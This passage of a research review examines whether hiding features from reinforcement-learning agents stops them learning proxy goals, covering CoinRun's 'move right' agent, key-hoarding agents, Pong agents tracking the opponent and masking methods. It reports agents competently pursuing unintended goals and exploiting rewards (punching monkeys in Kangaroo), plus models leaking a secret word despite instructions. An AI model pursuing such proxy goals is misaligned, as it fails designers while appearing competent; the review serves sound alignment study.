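# Does restricting what an AI agent perceives restrict the goals it learns?

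## Shortcuts, learned goals, and where training can restrict what an agent uses

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Several rules usually fit the training data about equally well, and the system may not learn the one its designers intended. For example, a program meant to recognise cows may respond to grass instead. Developers have therefore tried to restrict what a system uses by hiding part of its input, penalising its explanations when they point to the wrong features, steering its attention, or limiting how much information it takes in. Much of this work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Agents, which act in an environment over many steps, raise a harder question, because an agent that no longer relies on a misleading cue may still pursue the wrong outcome.

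### Agents and their training

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as the pixels of a game screen. It updates its internal state and then acts according to its policy, the rule that maps this state to an action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + …].

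A feature is any property of the observation that a decision could depend on, such as the colour of a patch, the position of a wall or the distance between two objects. The training distribution is the range of situations that training draws from and how often each occurs. Situations unlike these are out-of-distribution.

Murphy describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward. This is a fair description of what the training algorithm optimises, but using it to predict where a trained agent will head in an unfamiliar place can give the wrong answer.

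### Shortcuts in a classifier

The failure is easiest to see in supervised learning, where the training data pair each input with its correct answer and there are no sequences of actions to worry about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement and dropped to guessing once location no longer gave the answer away. Shape was the intended feature, the property on which the designers wanted decisions to depend. Location was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and no test on images from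 the same distribution could have told these three rules apart. Nor could the network have inferred from its data which rule the designers meant. (A convolutional network, a type built to treat a shape alike wherever it appears, could not have taken the location shortcut at all.)

The same problem occurs with real data. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

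Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how much a shortcut can reduce accuracy on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a corner of each image, with a shade that depended on the digit in training and was random in the test. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test, compared with 98% and 96% on the unaltered digits, so the shortcut slightly raised training accuracy. They also discuss a model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals in the data had given patients with asthma better care. A doctor would want the model to consider asthma, which makes this misleading feature much harder to deal with than a grey square.

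### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example in an agent comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and earns a reward only for reaching the single coin at the far right. Obstacles in between kill the character on contact.

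In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, giving them 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

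At least two descriptions fit this behaviour. The agents might have been moving right, or heading for the wall at the end of every level. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "move right" is the better description.

An agent that crosses a whole level will run into some coins by accident. A follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

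The CoinRun reward correctly specified the goal. Agents were rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it lay, so those that ran past it scored badly on the same reward they were trained on. This differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward its designers wrote. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective that they build into training, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives are both to get the coin, while the revealed objective is to go right.

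The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, and the reward could not favour one over the other. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, which seems right, because every reward the agent received was accurate but the rewards were consistent with either goal. One could still argue that the designers specified the task badly, since choosing the training levels is part of specifying it.

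An agent's learned goal is the outcome it steers towards across new situations. "Move right" is a proxy goal, which means it earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in situations unlike those in training.

Proxy goals can survive training even when some levels expose them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose an agent's total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Because training is never perfect, it may settle for any policy within ε of the best,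 which includes the proxy policy if α is no larger than ε. For example, if one level in a hundred has a misplaced coin, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. The results were less encouraging in their maze experiment, where a mouse learned to reach cheese that always lay in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

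### What "pursues" means

In this literature, "pursuing a goal" describes a pattern in an agent's choices across new situations, not a conscious aim. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal when an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it.

Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if it is competent. In their main example, an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability and reveals no particular goal. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It navigated the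 obstacles well and followed the partner from penalty to penalty, even though its observations included the penalties.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that a policy traces through a new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over the rewards that an agent might be seeking. The second, p_dev(τ), averages over "devices", which are fixed rules from observation to action with no optimisation behind them. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

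They tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The estimated probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for one leading straight to where the goal used to be and 0.0674 for one of mostly random steps. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward. This gap seems to matter in practice, judging by the agent that picked up 59% of the coins, nearly all of them apparently in passing.

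A goal in this sense is an inference from the situations tested so far. "Move right" and "go to the wall" described the same behaviour until the wall became permeable, and a further test could separate "move right" from another goal that fits the same behaviour. Inferred goals can still predict what an agent will do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave maze agents new pairs of objects, and a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

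### Four places to restrict, three things to change

Training can restrict what an agent uses at four places.

- A restriction on the input removes features before they reach the policy, usually with a mask, a rule that deletes or blanks part of the observation.
- A restriction on the explanation leaves the input whole and adds a penalty when the model's explanation points at features that a person has marked irrelevant.
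- A restriction on attention trains the agent to give more weight to chosen parts of the scene, such as the places where human players look.
- A restriction on the amount of information charges the model for each bit of the input that its internal representation keeps, whatever that bit is about.

Only hiding makes a feature strictly unavailable, and even then something else in the observation may carry the same information.

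When such a method appears to work, the model's explanation can have changed without a change in the features the model uses, and those features can have changed without a change in the goal it pursues.

In Pong, an explanation of an agent's moves can look sensible but miss a feature the agent depends on. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the opponent's position is nearly as informative as the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) examined agents that scored well. Importance maps, which show which parts of the screen matter to a decision, suggested sensible reasons for the agents' moves. But with the opponent hidden, the agents could not even catch the ball.

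Training on explanations can produce the same gap. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, penalised image classifiers when their explanations placed importance outside the object in the picture. The average share of importance on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points, while average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Even when training does change the features a model uses, the change may be for the worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that suppressing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on others.

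The gap between features and goals is wider, because two agents can use the same features to pursue different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up one key. Only opened chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key in sight worked well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. An agent with the intended goal and an agent that hoards keys both have to perceive keys and chests, so a list of the features in use would not distinguish them, and hiding the keys would badly impair both.

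The CoinRun agent illustrates all three claims. Its network had two outputs, one choosing actions and one estimating the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues mapped the estimate's input gradient, which is how much the estimate would change with a very small change in each pixel. The map highlighted the end wall strongly and the coin occasionally, so from the map alone the coin might have mattered somewhat. But when they compared 950 images with and without a visible coin, its presence made no discernible difference to the estimate. Neither finding identifies the agent's goal. The estimate was highest beside the wall, yet the agent ran straight through the wall whenever it could.

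Suppose someone had trained this network until the map highlighted the coin. They would have to remove or alter the coin and compare the agent's behavior to learn whether the coin now affected the network's decisions. They would also have to place the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end to learn whether the agent was pursuing it. The later checks also test these two claims separately.

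## What withholding information can and cannot rule out

Withholding all information about a feature guarantees that an agent cannot respond to it, whatever the agent's policy or training. The guarantee covers only responses, so the agent may still find or break the hidden feature without responding to it.

### The identical-histories argument

Suppose a mask m turns the full observation oₜ at step t into m(oₜ). The agent's masked history, hₜ = (m(o₁), a₁, m(o₂), a₂, …, m(oₜ)), contains everything it has received and done. The agent draws its next action from a distribution π(a | hₜ) that depends only on this history. If two situations produce the same hₜ, the agent has the same probability of taking each action in both.

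The argument extends to whole episodes. Suppose two levels differ only in a hidden feature, and the difference never affects anything the agent can perceive. The agent's first observations match, so its first actions have the same probabilities. Each action has the same visible consequences in both levels, so the next observations match too, and so on to the end of the episode.

In CoinRun, for example, a mask might delete the coin from the screen. Two levels with the same terrain, one with the coin on a left-hand ledge and one with it on a right-hand ledge, would then look identical to the agent. If the agent heads for the left ledge with probability p and otherwise for the right, it does so in both levels. It therefore heads for the coin with probability p in one level and 1 − p in the other, an average of one half whatever p is. The agent cannot seek or avoid the coin based on the coin's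 location in each level.

An agent that cannot see the coin can still learn a habit that usually leads to it. The training reward still depends on the coin, so training can teach the agent where coins tend to be. "Move right" is one such habit. An agent can learn to prefer the right button without seeing the coin or the end wall, so hiding either one would not rule out the proxy goal that Langosco and colleagues found.

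The same reasoning appears in other parts of computer science. In distributed computing, where several machines have to reach agreement, *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) gives the standard definition, under which a machine cannot distinguish two executions if it passes through the same sequence of local states in both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that handle untrusted text. If two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, the parts of the output without the untrusted label are the same.

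### The data-processing inequality

Many masks leave some trace of what they hide, and the data-processing inequality covers these cases. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is how many bits knowing one variable tells about another. Let Z be the hidden feature, M the masked history and A the action. If Z can affect the action only through M, then

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; M).

The action cannot contain more information about the hidden feature Z than the masked history M does. A larger network or longer training does not raise this limit, since they only change how the agent processes M. If M contains no information about Z, the action must be statistically independent of Z.

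One practical use is to protect an agent from instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that stores some tool output in variables hidden from the language model that plans the next step. A separate, quarantined model can inspect a variable and extract information for the planner. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, the inequality limits each answer to one bit of information.

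### A target and a proxy

A small example shows why it matters which information is hidden. A target is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the agent succeeds by going to that side. A proxy cue, such as a coloured light, is on the same side as the target 95% of the time in training and 50% in deployment.

| Hidden from the agent | What the agent follows | Success in training | Success in deployment |
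|---|---|---|---|
| The target | The proxy | 95% | 50% |
| The proxy | The target | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | The target | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | The proxy | 95% | 50% |

When the target is hidden, the light is the agent's only evidence, so no policy can succeed more than 95% of the time in training. The light provides about 0.71 of the 1 bit the agent needs. In deployment it provides none, so every policy succeeds half the time. An agent that fails in deployment does not necessarily have a proxy goal, because an agent that pursued the target but could not see it would also follow the light.

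Hiding the light removes this failure as long as there is no third cue. Suppose a shadow also falls on the target's side of the room in every training episode, but on a random side in deployment. An agent that follows the shadow scores 100% in training and 50% in deployment, even with the light hidden.

When the agent sees both the target and the light, following the light lowers its training performance by only 5 percentage points. That loss is small enough for the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues to be relevant.

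### How hidden information gets back in

Third cues are common in real data. Fairness researchers met this problem early, when designers tried to prevent discrimination by deleting attributes such as sex or race from the input. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this approach "fairness through blindness" and points out that other attributes may still encode the deleted one, even if nobody has noticed.

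Radiologists widely believed that identifying a patient's race from medical images was almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it from X-rays and reached scores of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they covered the regions that saliency maps had marked as important, the score fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. When they divided the images into a three-by-three grid, a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. The study shows that a developer could not withhold race by masking a few suspicious regions, but it doesn't show that a network trained to diagnose disease would use race, because these networks were trained to predict it.

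An agent can also recover hidden information over time. For example, a flying robot with no wind sensor can't infer the wind from a single camera frame, but it can detect its drift over several frames and correct its course. The identical-histories argument doesn't apply here, because the histories in calm and windy weather differ even though the first frames match. To know what a mask withholds from an agent with memory, a developer has to compare whole histories, including the results of the agent's own actions.

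Removing an agent's memory may not be enough to withhold information from it, because the agent can leave a mark in its surroundings and read it later. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) constructs decision problems in which an agent has an incentive to use one decision to pass along the value of a variable.

Telling a language model to disregard something does not withhold it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. A second model then tried to match the word to one of two stories. Its accuracy reached 79%, against 50% for guessing, even though the word never appeared in the stories, because the secret had influenced their topics, imagery and settings. The leak disappeared for short pieces such as jokes.

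*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found something similar with fictional characters. The prompt contained information hidden from the character, such as a remark the character could not hear or a private message the character could not read. Net use of the hidden content in the character's replies was 74.7 percentage points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, and 35.6 for speech in a language the character didn't know. The model's input included the information in every case, so the identical-histories argument does not apply.

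### Acting on what the agent cannot see

A mask restricts what an agent perceives but doesn't change how its actions affect the world. For example, suppose a cleaning robot can cross a room by a left or a right route, and a vase stands on one of them. Its designers hide the vase from the robot so that it won't learn goals about the vase. The robot then chooses the left route with the same probability wherever the vase stands. If the vase is equally likely to be on either route, the robot runs into it half the time. A robot that could see the vase might have learned to go around it.

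An agent can use many features, like the vase, either badly or well. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a tool that hides names from a language model during data analysis, so that it relies on the data rather than on prior associations with, say, a well-known gene. Disease names also carry prior associations, but they identify the subject of the analysis, so the tool lets its user choose which columns to hide. Hiding the asthma record in the pneumonia data would likewise have removed useful information.

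### When ignoring an instruction costs little

If an agent learns during training to ignore an input, the result can be much the same as if its designers had hidden that input. Robotics papers from 2025 and 2026 derive how little the agent can lose by doing this.

The robots use vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction, and which learn by imitating demonstrations. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action, and let H(X | Y) be the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once Y is known. The four-step derivation in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action.

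1. A policy that uses both inputs can bring its average loss down to H(a | v, ℓ), the uncertainty about the action that remains given both.
2. A policy that ignores the instruction can bring its loss down to H(a | v).
3. The difference, H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the image is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so this equals what the action adds about the instruction, H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).
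4. The action cannot remove more uncertainty about the instruction than there was, so the difference is at most H(ℓ | v).

If the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, then

L(image and instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(image and instruction) + ε,

where each L is the lowest loss that kind of policy can reach. Xu and colleagues argue that ε is small in most robot datasets. A demonstration has many frames but one instruction, and the frames often give the instruction away. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

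A small loss can still mean frequent failure. Suppose a demonstration lasts 200 frames. The first two frames are equally consistent with either of two tasks, and every later frame shows which task the robot is doing. On average, the image then leaves 2/200 = 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. But a policy that ignores the instruction has to choose a task in the first two frames, and it chooses the wrong one half the time.

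In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the instructions hidden and measured how much this reduced its success rate. Over 24 tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, hiding the instructions made little difference where each scene had one task. In the part of LIBERO where the same scene serves several tasks, success fell from 97.4% to 9.8%, roughly the rate expected from picking among its ten tasks at random.

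Lian and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that standard models degenerate into policies that ignore language. The model that received instructions scored 97.4% where the instructions mattered, so it must have used them. After training on real robot data, the standard model scored 55.2% in an unfamiliar simulator, while the model without instructions scored near zero. The bound implies that a model loses little by ignoring an instruction, but an ordinary model may still use it.

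### Why training may settle on the cheaper policy

Gradient descent improves a network through many small adjustments that each reduce the loss, and for several reasons it might end at a policy that ignores the instruction.

One is simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the policy p that minimises

(bits needed to describe p) + N × (excess loss of p per example),

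where N is the number of training examples. If ignoring the instruction costs ε per example and following it takes K more bits to describe, this learner follows the instruction only once Nε exceeds K. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10,000, that takes a million examples. If ε is exactly zero, more data of the same kind never helps, and the developers need data in which the same scene comes with different instructions. Marty and colleagues tested their account on coloured digits with added watermarks, where the networks switched features much as it predicted. Whether it gives useful numbers for a robot is a separate matter.

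The order in which a network learns features may matter too. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network can reduce its loss using some of the predictive features and never learn the others, because little error remains to drive further learning once it predicts the training examples well. The feature it learns first may not be the most useful one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a toy task with two sensors in which the network first learned to use the sensor that reduced the loss less.

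*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the part of the model that produces movements is pushed towards the image-only policy because it usually starts from random values. The researchers therefore trained that part on images and actions first and introduced instructions afterwards. In a pick-and-place test with unfamiliar objects, success rose from 56% without the first stage to 84% with it. On a harder benchmark that swaps objects' positions or names a different object in the instruction, two widely used models scored zero and the new method averaged 27%. Swapping positions also defeats a policy that replays memorised movements, so a zero there is not purely a failure to use language.

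Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, that the data alone do not determine the outcome. They trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so that the viewpoint identified the task. They then gave the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other and counted how often the robot took the shortcut of attempting the task that matched the viewpoint. The rates varied widely between models trained on the same data. A small model called SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while a version of it built on a different vision-language model took it most often. In the models whose internal layers they examined, the image pushed the early layers towards the shortcut, and the models differed in how far the later layers used the instruction to correct this.

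Robots can also neglect the image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies in which the instruction selects a familiar movement or location, and vision only adjusts how the robot moves. The same kind of bound would apply here, since a policy loses little by not using the image to find an object if the instruction nearly determines the object's location in training.

### Causal diagrams of incentives

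The target-and-proxy example was small enough to solve by hand. For larger systems, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which variables an optimal agent would use. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the utility it maximises and other variables. Arrows show what causally affects what, and an arrow into the decision means the agent observes that variable when it decides.

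They define two concepts about information. A variable has *value of information* if observing it would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would change the decision. A diagram permits a response incentive if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after deleting the arrows from observations that add nothing useful to the others.

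Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education and so their grades. Gender affects none of these. Race has no value of information, because the school already provides any information about grades that race would add. Race can still have a response incentive, because changing it would change the school and therefore the prediction. Removing the school from the input removes this incentive, but race would then be informative if the predictor got access to it, for instance through a correlated input.

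The method reproduces the table when applied to the target and the light, with the target's position affecting the light. An agent that sees both has no incentive to respond to the light, since the target already shows which way to go. If the target is hidden, the agent has an incentive to respond to the light, and it still responds to the target indirectly, through the light.

A third concept, the *instrumental control incentive*, covers the agent's effects. An agent has this incentive on a variable if influencing the variable is a way of gaining utility. The diagram permits this whenever a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility, even without an arrow from the variable back to the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts may change the user's opinions, which affect later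 clicks. The system cannot observe the changed opinions when it chooses a post, because they do not exist yet, but it can still gain by changing them. Their remedy is to change the objective so that it rewards the clicks that a separately trained model of the user would predict. If breaking the vase has no effect on utility, however, the robot has no incentive to control it and may break it as a side effect.

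These results apply to a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the analysis of value of information to several decisions, provided that the agent remembers anything that would be useful later and that it could not find out again. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships.

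If no directed path leads from a variable to the decision, changing that variable cannot change what the agent does. This is the only one of these conclusions that covers every policy. The conclusions about value of information, response incentives and control incentives all concern optimal policies. When a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but a trained agent may have found a different policy. For example, the agent in the table that sees both cues and follows the light has no incentive to follow it and is 5 points short of the optimum. The ε bound has a similar limitation, since it compares the best policies of two kinds but does not show which kind training will find.

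## Removing features from the input

A developer who suspects that an agent relies on the wrong feature can remove that feature from the input. Doing this well takes four steps.

1. Change the suspect feature, leave everything else alone, and watch whether the agent behaves differently.
2. Choose how to remove it, for instance by deleting an object from a list or painting over part of the image.
3. Retrain the agent on the reduced input. An agent that has learned to depend on a feature will usually just fail when the feature disappears.
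4. Test the retrained agent with the feature absent, moved and reversed.

Reversal is the most sensitive of these tests. In the earlier example of a target and a light, an agent that follows the light still succeeds half the time when the light is on a random side, but never when it is always on the wrong side. If the light's position still affects an agent that supposedly cannot perceive it, the mask is letting information about the light through. The retrained agent may also have learned another shortcut, which these tests would not detect.

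### The opponent in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and an agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. The importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles but did not reveal that the agents depended on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues found this dependence in a different kind of agent, whose decisions a person can read.

This agent, called a SCoBot, is a concept bottleneck model, which means that it turns its input into a small set of named concepts and decides from those alone. It works in stages:

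- An object detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as type, size, position and previous position.
- Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
- A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers by reinforcement learning. An algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether a distance exceeds 15 pixels.

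In Pong, the tree chose moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To see why this worked, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

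They tested this explanation with two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer matches the ball's. SCoBots and standard pixel-based networks trained on ordinary Pong both fell to the level of random play on NoEnemy. Random play scores about −20.7 in the ordinary game.

The researchers used concept pruning to remove the shortcut. In this method, a person deletes concepts before training, which can mean a whole object, a property such as colour, a type of relation, or one relation between particular objects. Here they deleted the opponent and every relation involving it. The retrained agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 without pruning, and could also play NoEnemy. They did not need to see the opponent, because it struggles to return vertical shots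 wherever it stands.

Pruning can also lower performance. In Boxing, the pruned agents averaged 69.0 and the unpruned ones 97.1. The removed features included the fighters' previous positions and speeds, which show how they are moving, though the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing any one feature. Pruning also does not correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues got their agents to complete the level by adding a reward for approaching the joey.

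### Games that should have been easier

A low score in an altered game could mean that the game has become harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore focused on changes that make games easier. Their software, HackAtari, edits a game's memory while the game runs. For instance, it makes the Pong opponent lazy by resetting its paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. HackAtari includes more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

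Against the lazy opponent, the score of agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 18 to −15. Agents trained with four other algorithms lost between 18 and 37 points. Agents trained with IMPALA, an algorithm designed for training on many machines at once, fell only from 9 to 6. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. The score of agents trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, fell from 27 to 0, while that of IMPALA agents rose from 33 to 35.

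About 130 people took part in an online study to check that the altered games were easier. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games, slightly lower in one, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a different maze. On the altered versions, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based algorithms did worse. SCoBots did better, losing less than 30% in 9 games.

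Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The lazy opponent is good evidence for this, because it breaks one known correlation and leaves the agent's own task almost unchanged. Some of the other drops have more than one explanation. PPO agents' scores fell from 13,525 to 0 in a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts. The agents might have learned to score by punching monkeys, a strategy that would fail in the altered game even if they perceived every feature correctly. A network may also respond erratically to any screen that looks unlike those in training.

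### Masks that keep only the objects

Somebody had to suspect the opponent before deleting it. A more general approach is to keep the objects and remove everything else. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, call their version OCCAM, after Occam's razor. They compared four kinds of mask:

- Object masks keep the appearance of each object and blank out the background.
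- Binary masks replace each object with a plain white rectangle.
- Class masks give each rectangle a shade that depends on the type of object.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

They trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games, with three training runs for each kind of input, and then tested the agents on altered versions of the games without further training. The table gives the agents' Pong scores. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results.

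| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 | Not given |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of object properties | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

These results are surprising because none of the masks hides the opponent in ordinary Pong. The masked agents received the opponent's position throughout training but mostly learned to follow the ball. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a network tends to learn whichever feature is easiest to extract. Their networks learn relations between nearby things more easily, and the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle. This fits the last row of the table, where agents that received the objects as a list of numbers instead of a picture lost almost every point.

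However, removing more detail did not lead to better results. Object masks, which keep the most detail, gave the best result against the lazy opponent. For binary masks, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 20, so some training runs probably still produced agents that depended on the opponent.

Test conditions can matter as much as the input. The OCCAM and HackAtari studies both tested agents from the same public collection, trained with C51, a relative of DQN. Against the lazy opponent, the agents' scores fell from 20.81 to 18.00 in the OCCAM study and from 5 to −13 in the HackAtari study. One difference is that the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time in the HackAtari tests, but never did so in the OCCAM tests. A developer who had run only the OCCAM test might have concluded that the C51 agents barely used the opponent.

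Masks helped most when the alteration was purely visual. In Boxing, the researchers coloured the player red and the opponent blue, and the pixel agents' score fell from 96 to −2. Agents with binary masks, which remove colour, scored 99 before the change and 96 after, while agents with object masks, which keep colour, fell from 97 to 77. Masks helped much less when the alteration affected how a game works. With every car in Freeway stopped, agents scored no higher than 8 with any kind of input, compared with 30 or more in the ordinary game.

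In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks, which the masks deleted as background. The masked agents still scored about 8,000 on the normal river, slightly more than the pixel agents, because they could learn its layout through repeated play. When the researchers replaced it with a straight river of constant width, the pixel agents scored 6,689 and the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932. The masks had led the agents to use another shortcut, a memorised route, which their scores on the normal river did not reveal.

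### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Robots and self-driving cars often learn by imitation, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. Removing accurate information from the network's input can improve its behavior. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive. One receives images of the road ahead and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked.

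Both models predict the expert's actions well. The light is an excellent predictor because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. But on the road, the first model brakes only when the light is already on, and the light comes on only when the model brakes, so if the light is off as it approaches a pedestrian, it never starts braking. It treats an effect of braking as the cause. The light is hidden from the masked model, which has to use the pedestrian instead.

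De Haan and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where something similar had happened. One policy also received the car's recent path, from which it could work out the expert's previous actions. It predicted the expert's actions on new data better than a policy without the path (perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far (145 compared with 269) and collided nearly twice as often (6.49 times compared with 3.38). A developer who chose between the policies by how well they predicted the expert's actions would have picked the worse driver.

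To study the effect more closely, de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number on the screens of Atari games. In Pong, the imitators with the number predicted the expert better and scored worse. The researchers then treated each feature as a possible cause of the expert's actions and searched for the right mask:

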